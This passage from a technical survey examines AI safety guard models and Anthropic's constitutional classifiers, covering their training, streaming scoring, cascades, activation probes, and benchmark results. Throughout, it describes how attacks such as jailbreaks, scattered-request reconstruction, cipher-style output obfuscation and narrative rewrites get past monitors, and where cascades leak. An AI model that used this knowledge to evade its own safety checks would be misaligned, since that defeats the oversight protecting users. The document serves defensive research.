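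Google, IBM, NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI and Alibaba have also released guard models. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, announced in September 2025 (Qwen, 2025), assigns a risk level as well as a category. The middle level covers controversial content, and the operator can set the threshold to strict mode, which treats this content as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats it as safe.

The choice of mode matters when reading published scores. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the 8-billion-parameter version an average F1 score of 90.0 out of 100 on seven English prompt sets. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as $2PR/(P+R)$. But the average uses the better mode's score for each set. Strict mode alone averages 86.2 and scores below 69 on two of the sets. An operator has to choose a mode before seeing the traffic, so the lower average is closer to how strict mode would perform on these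 sets.

### Guards that take a policy at run time

Llama Guard can accept new categories, but it was trained on variations of a single taxonomy. Some newer guards are trained specifically to apply policies that were not in their training data. OpenAI released two of these in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which it fine-tuned from its open gpt-oss reasoning models. The developer supplies a written policy and the content to judge. The model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a conclusion, and the developer can read that reasoning.

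OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with the usual way of building a classifier, in which people label thousands of examples under a policy and the classifier trains on those labels without seeing the policy. The classifier has to infer the policy from the examples, so changing the policy means retraining. Llama Guard falls between the two because its training examples included the categories. OpenAI first developed the reasoning method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI gave the model policies and content to label, and rewarded it for matching the judgements of human experts.

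The training clearly improved accuracy. In an internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model got 46.3% of items right, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it came from, and the smaller one got 43.6%, compared with 32.1%. Both safeguard models still made at least one mistake on more than half of the items.

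OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform the reasoning guards, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. The reasoning guards are also slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI recommends them where harms are changing quickly, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, there are too few examples to train one, or a well-explained label matters more than speed. In areas such as biology, OpenAI's own systems use small classifiers to pick out relevant traffic and Safety Reasoner to examine it. Anthropic's approach, described in the next section, uses a written constitution to generate the large set of training examples that a conventional classifier needs.

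None of the labelling tests in OpenAI's report involves text written to mislead the guard. The report also measures how well the models follow their instructions when a user tries to override them, and the safeguard models tended to do worse than the originals. In one test, where a user's message tries to make the model say that access is granted, the larger safeguard model scored 0.73 against its original's 0.78, and the smaller one scored 0.51 against 0.64. OpenAI ran these tests with the models acting as chatbots, which is not their intended use, so the results only hint at how a hostile document could affect a guard that reads it. OpenAI also cautions that the models' visible reasoning can include invented material, such as rules that are not in the policy.

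Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, describes a guard that accepts new policies without the long reasoning. The developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence. Shieldstral, which has only 3 billion parameters, computes a raw score for "yes" and another for "no", $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, and converts them into a probability:

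$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

This keeps Llama Guard's adjustable threshold. Mistral AI argues that a model trained on a fixed set of policy labels learns only those policies. It therefore wrote groups of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite safe texts so that each broke one policy but not a similar one. Inan and colleagues deleted categories from their training prompts with the same aim, but Mistral AI's method uses finer distinctions. Mistral AI reports that, in its own tests, the resulting model matches or beats open guards up to seven times its size.

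### Unfamiliar and disguised prompts

Most of the scores so far come from the makers of the guards. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guards independently at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. The test set had 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 of them from public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and most presented a harmful aim as a business, research or security matter. Each guard judged each prompt once, without a model's answer.

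Young's main finding is that every guard was less accurate on the new prompts, with the largest drop for Qwen3Guard, from 91.0% to 33.8%. But accuracy also counts harmless prompts, which made up about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts and only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much higher on the public set, even if it recognises harmful prompts equally badly in both. To remove this effect, the table shows the share of harmful prompts each guard caught, calculated from Young's totals. The ranges allow for any result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

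| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 64.1% |
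| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97.3% |

The three guards that did best on public prompts did perform worse on new ones, catching more than four in five of the harmful public prompts but no more than half of the harmful new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B's apparent fall of 26 points is almost entirely due to the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets, because it missed nearly four in five harmful prompts in both. This poor result may partly reflect how "harmful" was defined. Many of the public prompts were jailbreaks copied from the internet, and a role-play set-up with no harmful request may not violate any of Llama Guard's categories.

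Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy fell least, but it had little accuracy to lose, since it consistently caught about half of the harmful prompts and failed to pass a third of the harmless ones. The small drop is therefore weak support for Young's suggestion that this guard may suit real deployments. Young also suggests that smaller guards may generalise better, but the evidence for this is weak too. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful prompts than the 8B version but got far more harmless ones wrong, and lowering the 8B version's threshold might have the same effect.

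The new prompts have weaknesses too. There are only 145, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young designed them expecting them to work. Some are hard to call harmful. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and allowing it is arguably correct. The study also left out Llama Guard 4, multi-turn conversations, and commercial systems such as Anthropic's classifiers, whose terms of service restrict this kind of testing.

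Two of the guards sometimes failed differently, by answering the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%, and some of the answers contained harmful material. Inan and colleagues had warned in 2023 that Llama Guard could produce unsafe text if someone prompted it as a chatbot. In most products the user would never see the guard's output, so the more practical danger is that the system receives no verdict. The system has to be designed to block in that case.

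Language is another source of unfamiliar input. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of safety policies for African languages, found that every family of guards it tested scored highest in English, where the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 97.26 out of 100. The paper calls such results a "deceptive ceiling" because they do not carry over to languages with little training data. The original Llama Guard was fine-tuned only on English data, so even an undisguised request in another language differed from its fine-tuning examples.

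The fall in accuracy probably has several causes. Young suspects, but cannot prove, that some guards were trained on the public prompts or close copies of them. Even without such copying, a guard learns whatever separates harmful from harmless examples in its training data. Harmful requests in public collections usually state their aim in explicit words, which are enough for a guard to label them correctly, but a request phrased as routine office work lacks those words. This explanation fits an experiment in which Young gave five guards the prompt templates of other guards as well as their own. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across seven templates. Young takes this as a sign of real understanding, but it would also happen if the guard's criteria for harm were fixed in its weights and the instructions made little difference.

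Some disguised requests also lack the information needed to judge them correctly. If someone claims to be a supplier and asks how to get into a company's database, the words are the same whether the claim is true or false, so a classifier that sees only the prompt cannot tell the two cases apart, however much it is trained. Checking the answer provides more information, because general advice about contacting the IT department is harmless whoever asked for it, while working instructions for getting past a login can be harmful.

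## How constitutional classifiers are trained and run

Anthropic uses its written rules mainly to produce training data. Other models write examples that fit the rules, and a constitutional classifier learns the rules in advance from those examples. This allows the classifier to be fairly small and fast, but changing the rules requires generating new examples and training it again.

### From rules to training examples

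Sharma and colleagues published the constitution for one version of their classifiers, which covers only chemical weapons. Its rules on harmful content forbid any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising Schedule 1 chemicals, those on the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest list. They also forbid help with evading export controls, order screening and supplier checks for chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2.

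The list of harmless rules is much longer. Many entries describe ordinary chemistry, such as making soap or running a high-school experiment. Others describe harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing scams and counterfeit money. These are listed as harmless because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons, and the guarded model is relied on to refuse other harmful requests. The remaining entries are everyday requests, from cooking lessons to essay writing. Some of them use the vocabulary of the harmful rules in an innocent setting, such as release systems for a computer program, presumably so that the classifier doesn't treat those words alone as signs of a weapon.

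A helpful-only model then writes requests that fall under the various rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to each request. A model with safety training would refuse to write much of this material. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so a separate prompted model filters out the refusals. If they stayed in the data as examples of harmful answers, the classifier would learn to treat refusals as harmful.

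Attackers rarely word their requests as plainly as these examples, so Sharma and colleagues disguise the examples by translating them into other languages, paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt, applying known jailbreak techniques, and combining several of these changes. The changes aren't meant to alter the meaning, so each new version keeps the original's label, and one request can produce many training examples.

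The team can also have the helpful-only model write new attacks, a process called automated red-teaming. They give it forbidden requests from the synthetic data and descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. For attacks that are long or spread over several turns, the model first writes a template, which further calls to the model fill in.

These invented attacks helped the classifiers in Anthropic's first bounty programme, but the team left them out when it trained the chemical-weapons version. The automated process also produced supposedly harmless requests, but many were so close to what the rules define as harmful that their labels interfered with training. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to keep an invented attack only if it gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

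Finally, they add a large pool of harmless requests and answers that outside contractors collected. They did not use customers' conversations for this.

Llama Guard's training data relied on hand labelling. In Anthropic's pipeline, each text is written to illustrate a rule, and that rule determines its label. The team can therefore produce far more data and respond quickly to a new weakness by adding a rule or a disguise. But a poorly defined rule, or a model that misapplies one, produces many wrong labels.

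### Why the harmless rules matter

Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers caught fewer attacks when trained without the examples generated from the harmless rules. Adding those examples to training data that already included the contractors' pool of harmless text improved robustness by more than 40%. One would also expect the examples to keep a classifier from refusing too many innocent requests.

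Harmless training examples can improve the detection of harmful ones because they affect where the operator sets the threshold. Sharma and colleagues compared the classifiers at a fixed limit on false positives. A classifier trained on little ordinary chemistry gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, so its operator has to raise the threshold to stay within the limit, and attacks with middling scores get through. Better harmless examples lower the scores of innocent questions, so the operator can lower the threshold and catch those attacks.

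The team also removed one group of harmless rules at a time: ordinary chemistry, harm unrelated to chemistry, and everyday requests. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both. In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false positives further by finding subjects that a classifier wrongly blocked, adding harmless rules for them, and retraining.

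Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku and got the best results from the base model, which had only been through general pretraining on text. The other two were the finished assistant, with its safety training, and a helpful-only version. The researchers suggest that later training instils broad associations about harm, such as a general suspicion of explosives, which interfere with learning a narrower definition. Prompted self-review, by contrast, relies on that later training.

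### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

The 2025 system has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The input classifier works much like Llama Guard. Instructions surround the conversation and end mid-sentence, and the classifier predicts whether the sentence continues with a verdict of harmful or not harmful.

Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block any attempt to teach the guarded model a code, whatever the code is for. Anthropic did this to protect the output classifier, which sees only the answer.

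The output classifier has a harder task because most chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it. Waiting to check the full answer would either delay it or catch the harmful part after the user had read it. The classifier therefore produces a new score at every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold.

To produce these scores, Sharma and colleagues added a small layer called a value head, which turns the classifier's internal state at each token into a number. They trained the classifier to minimise this loss, where a lower value means better predictions:

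$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $y$ is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The sum on the right runs over every token position $T'$. At each position, the classifier uses only the text up to that point to estimate the probability $p$ that the full answer will be harmful. The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is $-\log p$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so the loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for an uncertain one.

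The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ measures how well the classifier still predicts the next token, the task it learned in pretraining. It helps keep fine-tuning from damaging the classifier's general language ability, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight.

Two obvious choices for $p$ are the value head's score at the current token and its highest score so far, called the cumulative maximum. The score at token $t$ is $\sigma(z_t)$, where $z_t$ is the value head's raw output and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it into a number between 0 and 1. If the scores for four successive tokens were 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, the cumulative maximum would be 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7.

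The cumulative maximum matches how the classifier is used. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would stop this answer at the second token, and the lower scores afterwards would make no difference. Even a brief false alarm would stop a harmless answer, and training on the maximum penalises it accordingly. However, each training step adjusts the classifier only through the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, whereas direct scores provide a signal from every token.

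Sharma and colleagues start with direct scores and gradually change over:

$$p=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}\sigma(z_\tau).$$

The weight $\omega$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. After that, the classifier trains on the cumulative maximum alone.

Using a value head for the output classifier gives up some accuracy. Sharma and colleagues built the input and output classifiers both ways, and predicting a verdict in words worked better than a value head for both, with a larger difference for the input classifier. They kept the value head for outputs because it made streaming simpler.

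### Late stops and the gains from scale

A classifier may flag an answer only after the harmful part has reached the user, a serious failure that tests on finished answers can miss. Sharma and colleagues checked for this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. Where only the output classifier had caught the attempt, they cut the answer at the first token that crossed the threshold, leaving the text a user would have received. A language model compared these fragments with a helpful-only model's answers and judged 117 of them harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. Including the 3.3% it never blocked, the system failed to stop about 4.5% of attempts in time.

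The software around the classifier also has to stop the answer promptly. In the first bounty programme, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Because of this, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found the fault.

Larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks at the same false-positive limit when Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same data. Larger input classifiers also had a smaller gap in detection between familiar attacks and those built with unfamiliar techniques. In separate tests with Claude 3.5 Haiku, more training data helped substantially, and a wider range of disguises in that data generally helped too.

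Output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. However, the techniques were new only to the input classifier, because they changed the user's prompt and not necessarily the model's answer. Sharma and colleagues also suspect that the new attacks more often damaged the answers, which made them look suspicious. The result is therefore only weak evidence that output classifiers cope well with new kinds of answer.

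### One classifier for both sides of the exchange

Further testing at Anthropic found two classes of attack that the separate input and output classifiers often missed. In reconstruction, as Cunningham and colleagues call it, the attacker scatters a harmful request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and has the model reassemble it. In output obfuscation, the model writes its answer in disguised terms, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without the prompt.

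Both take advantage of the division of labour, because the harm is visible only to something that reads the prompt and the answer together.

Attacking this way makes the model perform worse, because having to decode the request and disguise the answer leaves it less capacity for the problem itself. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The difference between the two is concerning because an attacker could keep searching for a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

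Anthropic replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt before the model answers, then reads the answer in small batches with the whole conversation as context. The system stores its earlier computations so it doesn't process the conversation again for each batch. Cunningham and colleagues used the existing input classifier on the whole exchange, without any special training.

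The researchers expected the change to help with requests split into scattered pieces, as well as with disguised answers. When a model puts the pieces back together, its answer often begins to look like a cipher, which the input classifier had already learned to block. In red-teaming, attackers found fewer than half as many serious breaks per query as with the separate classifiers.

Some of that improvement may have come from using a larger classifier. The older system in this comparison checked answers with a model smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the exchange classifier was a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, and larger classifiers are generally more robust. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Still, the weakness they were fixing came directly from the missing context, and Brown and colleagues' prompted reviewers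 had also done better when they were shown the request.

### The two-stage cascade

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. Most traffic is obviously harmless and doesn't need such a capable classifier, so Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a classifier that uses less compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to the exchange classifier, which decides whether to block it.

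The first classifier, which uses less compute, can raise many false alarms because each one only sends the conversation to the second, more compute-intensive classifier. Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their stored red-team attacks, along with about 10% of all traffic. They set the second classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of the WildChat conversations by itself. The cascade blocks only what both classifiers flag, so it can't refuse more than 0.1% of those conversations, however many the first classifier flags.

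When a strong classifier checks only the requests that a weak one flags, an attack succeeds if it gets past either. If the weak classifier flags 98% of attacks and the strong one flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 93.1%, less than either rate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study, that a persistent attacker who gets the weak classifier to rate a request as harmless never has to get past the strong one.

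In red-teaming, the cascade had almost exactly the same rate of serious breaks as the single exchange classifier. The cascade's more compute-intensive classifier came from a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the test can't show whether adding a weaker classifier in front reduced robustness and the better model made up for it.

### A probe on the guarded model's activations

The cheap classifier still had to read every exchange from the beginning, even though the guarded model had just processed the same text. A linear probe avoids this by using the numbers that the guarded model has already computed. At each token $t$, it calculates

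$$p_t=\sigma\!\left(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\right).$$

The vector $\psi_t$ is a list of the model's activations at that token. In the main version, these are taken from every layer and joined end to end. The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight in $W$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total, called the logit, into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a positive logit corresponds to a higher probability. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, so the guarded model doesn't change.

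A single token can produce a high score by chance, and one high score is enough to stop an answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average logit over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(W^{\top}\psi_{t-k}+b\right).$$

Averaging the probe's scores over a 16-token window means that an isolated spike has little effect, but a sustained run of high scores still triggers the probe. Much shorter or longer windows gave worse results. In live use, the system instead uses an exponential moving average, in which older scores gradually lose influence, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

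Another problem is that each training label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The paragraph is then labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. If every token counts equally, the best the probe can do is give the paragraph a 50% probability of being harmful, although nothing in it is.

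Cunningham and colleagues solve this with a loss that gives different weights to different tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=16}^{T}w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=16}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

The weights $w_t$ are a softmax, so they add up to 1, and the exponential function gives most of the weight to the tokens with the highest logits. The temperature $\tau$, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the highest logits dominate. The sum starts at token 16 so that every average covers a full window.

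Suppose an exchange has only three scored positions, with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3. The probe scores the first two positions as very likely harmless and the last as very likely harmful.

| True label of the exchange | Average loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights penalise the probe heavily for correctly scoring the beginning as harmless. The softmax gives the beginning almost no weight, so the loss is close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm that would have cut off a legitimate answer, and the softmax makes that score account for nearly the whole loss.

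In tests, averaging and softmax weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it most. For probes, the combination also beat the gradual change to cumulative-maximum scores that Anthropic used in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues do not report testing the new loss on a full-sized output classifier.

The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. It did better than the small classifier that had screened traffic in the cascade, and almost as well as the one trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The main probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, even though the researchers had calibrated all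 of them to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations.

Probes improved considerably in a short time. In the 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the best probes were only about as good as classifiers 2% to 9% of the guarded model's size. Those probes used simpler training and judged only prompts about biological weapons, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

Researchers elsewhere have found similar signals in an open model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that small probes using only the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three public sets of harmful and harmless text. The study leaves robustness to attack for future work.

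### The production system

Anthropic's final design puts the probe in the cheap classifier's place. It screens every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, the system also runs an exchange classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines their logits:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

In the earlier cascade, the lightweight classifier had no effect on the final decision after it passed an exchange on. Here the probe's logit still has a weight of 0.55 in the final score, and the classifier's has a weight of 0.45. If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's evidence that the exchange is harmless narrowly outweighs the probe's evidence that it is harmful. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed.

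| System | Checks every exchange | Checks suspicious exchanges | Share passed on | Model guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Input classifier from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller output classifier | None | None | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Exchange classifier from Claude 3.5 Haiku | None | None | Claude Opus 4 |
| Two-stage cascade | Exchange classifier about a third the size of the next one | Exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 10% | Claude Opus 4 |
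| Production system | Linear probe | Probe and exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, combined | About 5.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The production system had the lowest rate of serious breaks of the four, at a small fraction of the earlier computing cost.

### Errors that do not coincide

One reason to combine the two scores is that the probe and the external classifier tend to miss different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared how pairs of checks ranked the same jailbreak attempts by how suspicious they were. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than two external classifiers did, although all three were trained on similar data.

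This matters because a second check helps only with attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two checks each miss a share $m$ of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two checks each miss 5% of attacks, both miss 0.25% of attacks when their errors are independent, about 2.6% when the correlation is 0.5, and the full 5% when they always fail together. A system that averages logits doesn't behave exactly like this, since one check's logit can outweigh the other's, but it benefits from independence for the same reason.

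The combined results fit this explanation. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let fewer attacks through than either alone. It also did better than averaging the two external classifiers, even though the probe, unlike a second external classifier, adds almost no compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for evaluation, which inflates the measured performance, but equal weights were already close to the best for the pairs that included the probe.

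The probe depends entirely on the guarded model's own computations, yet it added more to an external classifier than a second external classifier did. This complicates the common argument that a checker must be separate from the model it checks. The reason usually given is that a jailbreak which deceives the model will also deceive anything built from it. Results on self-review partly support this reasoning, since Brown and colleagues could write prompts that defeated the writer and the reviewer together.

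In self-review, the guarded model states a verdict in words, which an attacker can try to influence with instructions. A probe applies fixed weights to the guarded model's activations and doesn't follow instructions. A jailbreak may get a model to answer without removing the internal signs that the subject is dangerous, which would fit Phute and colleagues' finding that models could recognise harmful text they had just been tricked into writing. If so, the decision to block needs to be independent of the model's decision to answer, but it can use information from the same model.

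However, the experiment doesn't show that the probe's errors differed because it had access to the guarded model. The external classifiers are both fine-tuned language models that read text, while the probe is a simple formula applied to a larger model's activations. Any of these differences could have lowered the agreement. Testing a probe on an unrelated model's activations as it reads the same exchanges would help determine whether access to the guarded model matters.

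In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They also prompted the same model to label the requests. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to the prompted model, the combination had a lower error rate than either check alone. Two uses of one model can therefore complement each other, although the margins of error were wide and most of the results overlapped.

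The same study found that probes that average over a whole text can miss a harmful request inside a very long prompt, because thousands of harmless tokens dilute the signal. A linear probe of this kind missed 99% of such attacks. The team's preferred probe, which took the highest average over 10-token windows, missed 3%. Anthropic's 16-token average should help in the same way, but Cunningham and colleagues shortened the exchanges in their probe tests to at most 20,000 tokens, while many of the Gemini prompts were several hundred thousand tokens long.

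It is less clear how well probes withstand attacks designed to defeat them. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its plain-language account of the redesign, Anthropic claims that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. But in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had thought that probes might do worse than separate classifiers because probes are part of the model under attack, and they had not tested their own probes against adaptive attacks.

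The Gemini results are evidence against assuming that probes are generally harder to fool, though they don't settle the question. On a collection of existing jailbreak techniques, Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe missed 2.4% of attacks and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. But when another Gemini model rewrote the attacks as natural-sounding narratives, the probe missed 42.5% and the prompted model 20.7%. These tests covered only prompts about cyberattacks and used different probes from Anthropic's. Anthropic's own red-teamers attacked the probe and the external classifier as a single system, so their results don't show how well the probe would have resisted by itself.

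## Tests that set prompted reviewers against trained classifiers

Training a classifier takes a lot of data and computing, while a developer can write a review prompt in an afternoon. The extra work makes sense mainly if the trained classifier blocks attacks that a prompted model would miss. Anthropic tested this when it introduced its constitutional classifiers, and the trained classifiers did better than the prompted model. Three other studies found that prompted models did better than trained guards on at least some attacks.

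### Anthropic's test

Sharma and colleagues started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the October 2024 version, protected only by its own safety training, and compared four checks added to it. One was a pair of trained input and output classifiers, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other three prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify both inputs and outputs. The zero-shot version had only instructions, the chain-of-thought version wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the 32-shot version had 32 examples from the trained classifiers' data.

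All the attacks were disguised versions of ten questions about chemical weapons. The team built the disguises by combining published jailbreak techniques, weaknesses found in internal red-teaming, and changes to the text such as ciphers and translation. According to Anthropic's announcement, there were 10,000 prompts, an average of 1,000 versions of each question. Before grading, a language model turned any encoded answer back into plain English, so that harmful content counted in the attacker's favour even when it was encoded.

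Anthropic reported that its trained classifiers cut attack success from 86% to 4.4%, but the comparison was with no classifier, so these figures don't measure the advantage of training over prompting. Sharma and colleagues report that the trained pair was also more robust than all three prompted versions, but they show the prompted versions' success rates only in a bar chart, without the numbers. Of the four checks, the trained pair also added the fewest refusals and the least computation.

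In a separate experiment, the team varied the number of examples in the prompt. They used equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, all of which the zero-shot version had labelled wrongly. More examples generally helped, though the prompted model still didn't match the smaller trained classifier. Because each example lengthens the prompt, the team left out any that were 1,000 tokens or longer. The prompted model therefore never saw a long attack among its examples, while the trained classifiers had no such restriction.

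### How close the prompted versions come to self-review

In Anthropic's test, the prompted versions come closest to fresh-context self-review. A Claude 3.5 Sonnet model wrote the answer, and a separate call to a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with no further training judged it. The output check received only the answer and its instructions, so the user's story could not influence it directly.

This setup differs somewhat from a model reviewing its own finished answers. The paper calls the guarded model "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)" and the checker "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", so they may be two releases with different weights. The prompted versions also included an input check, which should make them stronger than output review alone because it gives them a second chance to catch an attack. No version had the model review its answer inside the original conversation, so the results don't show how well same-context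 review would have worked.

The zero-shot prompts gave the checker sensible warnings about role-play, code words and harmful passages buried in harmless text, and told it to flag anything it couldn't understand. But they defined the forbidden content only briefly, as information useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons, and left out the constitution's detailed lists of harmful and harmless subjects. The trained classifiers had learned from examples based on those lists, so they had a fuller definition of harm as well as training. A prompt containing the whole constitution might have narrowed the gap.

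### What limits Anthropic's result

The attacks were set before the test, and nobody revised them after seeing what each check blocked. Some came from red-teaming earlier prototypes, which may have included prompted classifiers, since Anthropic had tried those before training its own. If so, some attacks were selected because they beat a prompted classifier, which would put the prompted versions at a disadvantage.

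Anthropic also produced the training data, the attacks and the grading. It built a subset of 5,681 attacks with techniques that the training data did not contain. This subset tests whether the classifiers can handle new techniques, but not new subjects, because all the attacks concerned chemical weapons. The thousands of prompts also make the result look more certain than it is. If a classifier recognises the substance behind one of the ten questions, it may block hundreds of versions of that question for the same reason.

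Choosing the thresholds on the test attacks matters less, because the procedure adjusts only two numbers and so has little room to fit 10,000 prompts. Tuning the thresholds the same way would also help any prompted version. The chain-of-thought version would probably gain least, since reasoning tends to make a model's scores extreme.

There is therefore good evidence that a classifier trained for one narrow subject can outperform a larger prompted model on that subject. It is weaker evidence about trained guards in general, because most of them cover many subjects and were not built for the tests used to evaluate them.

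### Self-evaluation against Llama Guard 2

Brown and colleagues also gave their 100 harmful requests, with and without the attack strings, to Llama Guard 2 and to commercial moderation services.

When the checkers read only the request, with the attack string included, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 each had an F1 score of 100, and GPT-4 scored 99.5. Llama Guard 2 scored between 94 and 96. Among the moderation services, Microsoft's Azure service fell from 84 on plain requests to 6 on requests with the string, while OpenAI's scored only 18 even on plain requests.

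The prompted reviewers' lead was less consistent when the checkers also read the answer. On attacked exchanges where Llama 2 wrote the answers, Llama Guard 2 scored 85, ahead of Vicuna at 79 and Llama 2 at 53. Without the attack string, Llama Guard 2 beat all three open prompted reviewers whichever model had written the answers, and it did about as well as GPT-4. These scores are hard to interpret. According to the paper, an exchange counted as harmful whenever the request was, even if the model had refused, so a checker could lose marks for correctly passing a refusal.

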